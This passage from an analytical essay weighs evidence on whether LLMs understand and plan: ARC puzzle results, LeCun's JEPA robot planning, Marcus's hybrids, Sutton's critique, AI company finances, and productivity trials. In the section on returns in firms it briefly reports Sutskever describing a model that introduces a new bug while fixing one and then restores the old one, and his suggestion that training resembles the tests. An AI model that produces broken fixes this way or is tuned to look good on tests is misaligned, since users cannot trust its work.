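Later work suggests that TRM's ARC results come less from its recursive design than from how it was trained. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small, ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it did about as well as TRM on both sets of puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a network without recursion was competitive on ARC-AGI-1, although recursion helped a lot with Sudoku and mazes. A tidied-up version of TRM, in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on the harder set.

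TRM and Vakde's transformer both train on the worked examples from the test puzzles, with only the final answers hidden. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that such training can adapt a model to the test before the test begins. This is fair, since a person sees the examples too. CompressARC goes further and trains a new network on each puzzle, with no other data, which makes its 20% score remarkable.

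The larger contest entries were specialised in other ways. NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model, relying heavily on artificial puzzles. The 76-million-parameter model that Faisal mentions beat the team's score a year later at a fiftieth of the size. Frieder started from a general language model, removed parts of it and stored the rest at low precision to make it run on the contest's hardware. In his ARC-AGI-2 system, several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle while another agent revised their answers. He credits the score to many such choices rather than any single one.

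These results show that scale isn't necessary for a good deal of abstract reasoning in a fixed format. But TRM can't process text or play a game, so the results don't show that a small model could replace a large one. The small networks are more useful as evidence about how efficiently different systems learn from data. People don't need the thousands of altered copies of each puzzle that these networks are trained on, and language models had to be trained on much of the internet before they could do what a 7-million-parameter network learned from coloured grids.

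### LeCun's alternative

LeCun objects both to learning from text and to generating it one token at a time. Inception's Mercury models partly test the second objection, because they start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine many tokens at once. ARC Prize lists Mercury 3 Preview at 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, which generates one token at a time. Both did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The order in which they generate text doesn't seem to have limited either model.

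His own proposal changes what the network predicts. A video model that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and mostly pointless. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract description instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues published in June 2025, learns from video like this:

1. The software hides parts of a video clip.
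2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, the representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to guess the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the full clip and supplies the correct representation.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the guess and the copy's version.

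The encoder could describe every clip with the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Training helps prevent this by changing the copy only slowly and never adjusting it directly to reduce the error.

To control a robot, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the representation of the current scene and a movement of the arm, it predicts the representation of the next scene. The user supplies a picture of the goal. The software then tries hundreds of possible movements inside the model and scores each by

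distance = |predicted representation − goal representation|.

The system samples new movements close to the best ones, repeats this several times, carries out the best movement it found, and then observes the scene again. This is planning in the basic sense that the system predicts what its actions would do before it chooses one.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It always reached the right position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model that learns to imitate demonstrations, moved the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video.

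For the moving tasks, however, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the hand holding the cup. Without them, a planner that looks one movement ahead and tries to make the scene resemble the goal has the same trouble as someone who starts the three-block tower by putting B on C, because the first useful move may not look like progress. In April 2026 Wancong Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, reported a fix in which one model plans coarse steps and another fills in the movements. Given only the final picture, it moved objects successfully in 70% of attempts, while a single-level planner never succeeded. V-JEPA 2.1, another 2026 successor, improved grasping by 20 percentage points.

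These are real advances, but a toddler would find the tasks easy. According to Dina, LeCun's company AMI aims to build models that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. AMI doesn't seem to have published any robot results of its own, so the case for its approach still depends on work from Meta and the universities.

A small experiment also tested his broader idea that a world model should be separate from the part that produces language. In *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, Niimi (2026) trained a network with about 31,000 parameters on how smartphone brands, prices and ratings go together, then used its output to steer GPT-2, an old language model that he left unchanged. The combination predicted real product reviews better than a version that fed the same facts to GPT-2 directly, with a loss of 3.32 against 3.52. Niimi chose GPT-2 because a modern LLM might already contain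 such knowledge. That choice makes the experiment cleaner but less relevant to modern LLMs. Writing phone reviews also involves no planning.

### Robots and cars

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data a child receives through sight with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^14 bytes. The training text is about the same size, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

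The comparison is striking, but V-JEPA 2's results make it harder to draw a conclusion from. That model learned from over a million hours of video, about 60 times what the child has seen, and still dropped or missed the box three times out of four. Blind children also learn how the world works with far less visual data. Perhaps acting and observing the results is what matters for children, which is a different argument from one about text and video.

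He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with vast amounts of driving data have no car that can drive anywhere. The first claim still holds, but the second is weaker now that Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. In December 2025 the company described a system that includes a vision-language model built with Gemini, which helps with rare and complicated situations. The system also relies on laser sensors, detailed maps and an enormous amount of practice, so it is evidence that such systems can work, but not that they learn as people do.

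Language-based robot models are a more direct test. Developers take a model trained on text and images and train it to produce movements as well. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It first described the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then produced the movements. A version trained without web data was worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. Knowledge from text and captioned images therefore carries over to physical tasks, at least for recognising what to act on.

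Its successor π0.7, released in April 2026, folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It can also use pictures of intermediate goals generated by a separate world model, which is close to what LeCun recommends. In published results, the language-based robots do longer and more varied tasks than the JEPA ones, but they have had far more robot data. Octo was a weak baseline even in 2025, and nobody seems to have tested the best of each approach on the same tasks.

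The answers Feng and colleagues collected partly support LeCun. GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.0% of the planning questions right but only 56.4% of those about spatial relations, mirrors and changes of viewpoint. Claude Opus 4.8 got 63.5% and 42.5%. If these two models planned badly because they lacked any grasp of how actions lead to goals, we would expect them to do worse on the planning questions than on the spatial ones. They seem to have more trouble seeing where things are. Not every model fits this pattern. Kimi K3 did better on the spatial questions than on planning, and got only 10% of the rearrangement problems right.

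### Marcus's hybrids

Marcus's case for combining networks with symbolic programs goes back to an experiment from the 1990s. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, they tended to answer 1110. A one-line program that returns its input would get every number right, because its rule contains a variable that can hold any input. Marcus concluded that networks generalise well close to their training data, that explicit rules also work far from that data, and that a reliable system needs both.

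Purely symbolic programs do better on abstract puzzles than most people would expect. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples by changing and recombining its best candidates. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the NVARC network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won the year before with 24.03%. Changes in hardware and test puzzles may explain some of that gain, but the two methods evidently solve partly different sets of puzzles.

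A version of the same program also recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without finding Newton's law had failed at a similar task. Unlike an ordinary network, a program that searches for short formulas is designed to favor laws.

Neither Case and Danger nor Marcus wants the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Marcus claims that an LLM that runs code is already the hybrid he asked for. This has some force, because the interpreter follows exact rules that the network didn't have to learn. His opponents can answer that an accountant with a spreadsheet is not a new kind of mind, and that the network determines what code to write, when to run it and what to do with the result.

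Part of this dispute is over whether the model or the interpreter deserves the credit. But if the interpreter were essential, removing it should ruin the results, and it often doesn't. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the classical planners, and Astra completed nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without running code. Both wrote in something like symbols, which suggests that explicit notation matters more than a separate symbolic machine. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools also counts against the older version of the proposal, in which engineers choose the symbols. However, the separate machine is indispensable for proofs and for plans guaranteed to be the shortest.

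### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, called LLMs a dead end in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, although supporters of LLMs often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson." The essay argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

He argues that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, and changes when the result surprises it. A deployed LLM has no goal in the world that could make one outcome better than another, and its parameters stay the same whatever happens. He also thinks that training on human text is a way of building in human knowledge, so the bitter lesson may apply to LLMs too.

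Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks partly addresses this, because a model rewarded for passing tests has a goal beyond imitating people. But that learning normally stops before the model is released.

Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system scored 75.56% without changing its agents' parameters to learn the test games. The agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to consult later. This is learning from experience by any ordinary standard, though Sutton could reply that notes can hold only what the agent can put into words, and that even detailed notes may not be enough for a skill like riding a bicycle.

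His objection seems strongest for physical skills, and developers have begun to act on it. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a version of its robot model had practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and had updated its parameters from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, it did more than twice as much work per hour as before. The network had first learned from text and images from the web, so starting with imitation doesn't rule out learning from experience later. However, it learned in separate rounds of training, not continuously on the job. Continuous learning would be harder with a chatbot, because networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from those who wanted to mislead it.

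## Whether commercial success is evidence

No rival design has attracted nearly as many customers as LLMs. Supporters of scaling often treat this as a sign that the models can do the work people pay for, while some sceptics treat LLM companies' losses as a sign that the models can't. Both arguments concern understanding only in the sense of competence.

### Users, revenue and losses

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Most chatbot users pay nothing. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that businesses now provide more than half of the company's revenue. Revenue from all other sources came to at most about $4 per weekly user from July to September.

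Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. They are in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The main results appear in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

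| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating result | $0.6 billion loss | – |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss | – |

The adjusted results leave out pay in shares, which is a real cost. Counting OpenAI's $2.6 billion of it would raise the company's loss to $13.5 billion. The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

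Anthropic recorded most of its net loss because investors thought the company was worth more. Sacra, a firm that collects data on private companies, reports that $21.9 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and the lender may take ten shares instead of repayment, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $30 each, the company owes something worth $300 and has to record a $200 loss, although no money has left its account.

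Its ordinary business lost $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and on $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Many customers move to newer, more expensive models instead of keeping the savings, but competition is forcing prices down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts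 took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second quarter and the third.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In late November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank was worried about debt, and lenders could lose a great deal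 if profits arrived late, even if every model worked perfectly.

### The case for treating revenue as a test

One argument for treating commercial success as evidence is that revenue tests reliability across a far wider range of work than any benchmark could. A benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand problems chosen by researchers, and developers can train for it. Customers bring millions of problems, many involving private code or documents that can't have been in the training data, and they can stop paying if the answers are useless.

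Anthropic's customers seem to come back. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 spent over $10 million. The company puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. An increase that large is hard to explain by curiosity alone, though a company might try Claude once because its competitors are doing so.

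Companies don't always know what they are buying, though. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That was in June, just after the height of "tokenmaxxing", a fashion for using as many tokens as possible. Anthropic also has many customers, but Sacra reports that the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue.

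Even with these reservations, the argument works against the claim that LLMs are useless, but much less well against the claim that they are useful without understanding what they are doing.

### Why useful products need not understand

Pocket calculators sold in the hundreds of millions, and Google became one of the richest companies in the world by ranking web pages. Few people concluded that calculators understood arithmetic or that Google's search engine understood the web. The comparison isn't exact, because LLMs do a wider range of work than a calculator, but it shows that people will pay for a tool that is reliable at one part of a job if they can do the rest themselves.

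Users also catch many of the errors. Suppose a job takes an employee T minutes by hand, checking a model's draft takes c minutes, and the draft is right with probability p. If the employee throws away bad drafts and starts again, the job takes

c + (1 − p)T

minutes on average. This is less than T whenever p is greater than c/T. For a one-hour job with a ten-minute check, the model saves time if it is right more than 17% of the time. A model that was right half the time would cut the average from 60 minutes to 40, and a sensible company would pay for it.

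Without the check, the same company would need a much better model. If each undetected error took ten hours to fix, the model would have to be right more than 90% of the time to save any labour. Models can therefore bring in very large revenues from supervised work while remaining too unreliable to use unsupervised. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, attributes Anthropic's lead among corporate customers to its coding tools. Errors in code are unusually easy to find because programmers can run tests.

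Some of the prices may be too low to last. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, and customers might not pay twice as much. But the costs include developing future models, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells its answers for less than they cost to produce. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure. If investors are subsidising Anthropic's customers, the subsidy is much smaller than OpenAI's figures might suggest.

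Share prices are worse evidence than revenue, because they depend on what investors expect. In 2026, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had dropped to about $95 by the afternoon. That drop of about 15% did not reflect any change in Claude's competence.

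### Why losses prove no more

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he argues that this is probably now happening. He says the companies all use similar methods and data, so none has a "moat", an advantage that rivals can't copy. This leads to price wars, while training and running the models remain expensive. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family alone cost $10 billion to develop.

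Marcus got much of this right. He predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead, and Anthropic overtook it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Prices have fallen, and neither company is reliably profitable. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, which Landymore reports was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Marcus was less accurate about Anthropic's share sale. He wrote that the company would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion, but it reached that valuation five days later, and its shares then rose further.

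But his financial case would be just as strong if the models understood everything. Translators understand both languages, and competition still keeps many of them poorly paid. If five companies could each supply a tireless and perfectly competent accountant, they would bid the price down towards the cost of electricity and chips. Most of the benefit would go to customers, and the companies might well go bankrupt.

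The economist Dean Baker comes close to making this argument in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026). He contends that AI companies can't earn the trillions they need because capable AI is cheap. In his view, Chinese models that anyone can download do most of what people want, and almost nobody needs the expensive ones. That last point is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $17 billion quarter. But his pessimism about profits depends on the models being good, and he took his comparison of American and Chinese prices from one of them, Gemini.

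The immediate causes of the November sell-off had little to do with what models can do. Marcus points to the midterm elections and the change of leadership at Nvidia, the chip maker that had been financing many AI companies. In *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), published three days later, he attributes the collapse mainly to both the likely end of Nvidia's financing and the lack of a lasting advantage over competitors. Neither reason is evidence about whether models can plan or understand.

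Marcus also argues from reliability. He mentions studies that found poor returns, models that follow instructions badly, and companies that rehired staff after boasting about replacing them with AI. These points are more relevant to the question than the share prices, though he spends only a few lines on them. He also speculates about a recent Microsoft outage, saying that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused it, but he offers no evidence that it did.

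LeCun predicted a "big bubble explosion" in June unless AI companies raised their prices, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. That too is a claim about prices. The $1 billion invested in his own company shows that some investors like his design, but that is no better evidence than Anthropic's valuation.

### An illustration with invented probabilities

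How much a fact should change someone's mind about a claim depends on how much more likely the fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether LLMs understand, in the competence sense. Suppose also that large revenue has a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.6 if they don't, since useful tools often sell well. Learning of the revenue should raise this person's probability that LLMs understand from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The other rows work the same way, and all the probabilities are made up.

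| Evidence | Probability if models understand | Probability if they don't | Even odds move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large revenue | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| No large revenue | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Large losses | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Insurers cheaply cover unsupervised agents | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |

The last kind of evidence is less likely to appear than large revenue, even if the models understand. But it is far more informative, because it would rarely appear if they didn't understand.

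On these numbers, commercial failure would have been stronger evidence than commercial success is. If almost nobody had been willing to pay for LLMs after several years, sceptics could reasonably have asked why such a capable technology was so hard to sell. Instead, the companies have large revenue. OpenAI also has large losses, but these barely change the odds.

Updating again every quarter would also be a mistake. Ten quarters of good sales, each treated as new evidence with the same likelihood ratio, would raise a probability from 50% to 98%. But most of the sales have the same few causes, such as useful code and a boom in spending, so the tenth quarter adds very little evidence to the first nine.

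### Controlled trials with programmers

Trials avoid some of these problems by measuring what people achieve with and without AI. In an early trial, Sida Peng and colleagues at Microsoft and GitHub asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with access to GitHub's Copilot finished in 56% less time. A larger study by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the estimate was quite uncertain.

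For a trial published in July 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

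The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the leading models of the time were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. Their mistaken impressions matter more here, because using revenue as evidence assumes that customers can judge what they are buying. These developers were experts judging their own work, and they got even the direction of the effect wrong.

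METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back jobs they didn't want to do without it. Their reluctance suggests that they found AI valuable, but the first trial is a reason not to rely on their estimates of how much time it saved.

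In all of these trials, a programmer decided what to ask for and whether to accept the result, so the trials measure how useful a model is to a competent person. A big improvement could come from faster typing, better search or real planning. A trial that gave a whole job to an agent, with no one to correct it, would test planning and understanding more directly.

### Returns in firms

At least until early 2026, companies as a whole had seen much less measurable benefit from AI than the more favourable trials might suggest. The best-known figure is that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) mentions it as part of a backlash that seemed to vindicate Marcus. The figure comes from a group at MIT, which interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers and reviewed about 300 public projects. The group counted a project as a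 success only if it had a measurable effect on profits within about six months, a test that plenty of worthwhile software would fail. It also found that employees at most of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, and any time they saved would not have shown up in a pilot's results.

Better data show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their payroll records. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no detectable change in their pay or hours and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 or 2%. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, over 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

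Sutskever had made much the same observation in November 2025. He found it hard to explain how models could do so well on difficult tests while their economic impact was "dramatically behind". He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, apologises when the user complains, and then brings back the first one. He thought one possible reason was that developers choose reinforcement learning problems that resemble the tests. He compared the models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100.

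Slow commercial returns could reflect a failure of robustness, an explanation that fits the uneven results on altered problems. But returns can also be slow because companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Electric motors worked well in American factories for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first used them to replace the steam engine and only later redesigned the building.

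The gap has probably narrowed since Sutskever spoke. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later. But revenue only measures what customers spend, and new studies are needed to measure how much they benefited.

### Commercial facts that would be informative

Payment for finished work that nobody checks would be better evidence than a subscription. Some companies already come close to this. Intercom has charged 99 cents for each conversation that its customer service agent, Fin, resolves, and nothing for the rest. But it has also counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, and some of those customers had presumably given up. Most of the questions are also routine. Payment per solved problem would be stronger evidence if the problems were new and dissatisfied buyers could get their money back.

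A company's decision to remove its human backup is informative, and so is what it does next. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and started hiring people again. Laboratories have also left AI agents to run businesses by themselves, and most of those agents have lost money.

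Insurers could turn such experience into a number. If an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and an error costs $500 on average, an error rate of 1% means expected losses of $50,000 a month, while a rate of 0.01% means $500. An insurer that quoted a monthly premium close to $500 would be risking its own money on the agent's reliability. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. These requests don't prove that agents are unreliable, because insurers also avoid risks for which they have no history of claims.

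Driverless cars show what such a history can establish. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's interest in the study calls for some caution, but a claims record includes failures as well as successes and comes from real streets.

Developers could also show real confidence in their agents by accepting liability for the full damage the agents cause, without raising prices much. Their standard terms usually limit what they owe a customer to roughly what that customer has paid, so a mistake that costs the customer $1 million might cost the developer a few thousand. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, expects liability to become a serious problem for developers as their agents act more independently.

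The most direct evidence would be the share of agents' unsupervised jobs that went wrong, including abandoned jobs and errors that customers discovered months later, with new kinds of problem reported separately from routine ones. Companies that use agents heavily must already have some of this information, but they have little reason to publish it if the error rates are high.
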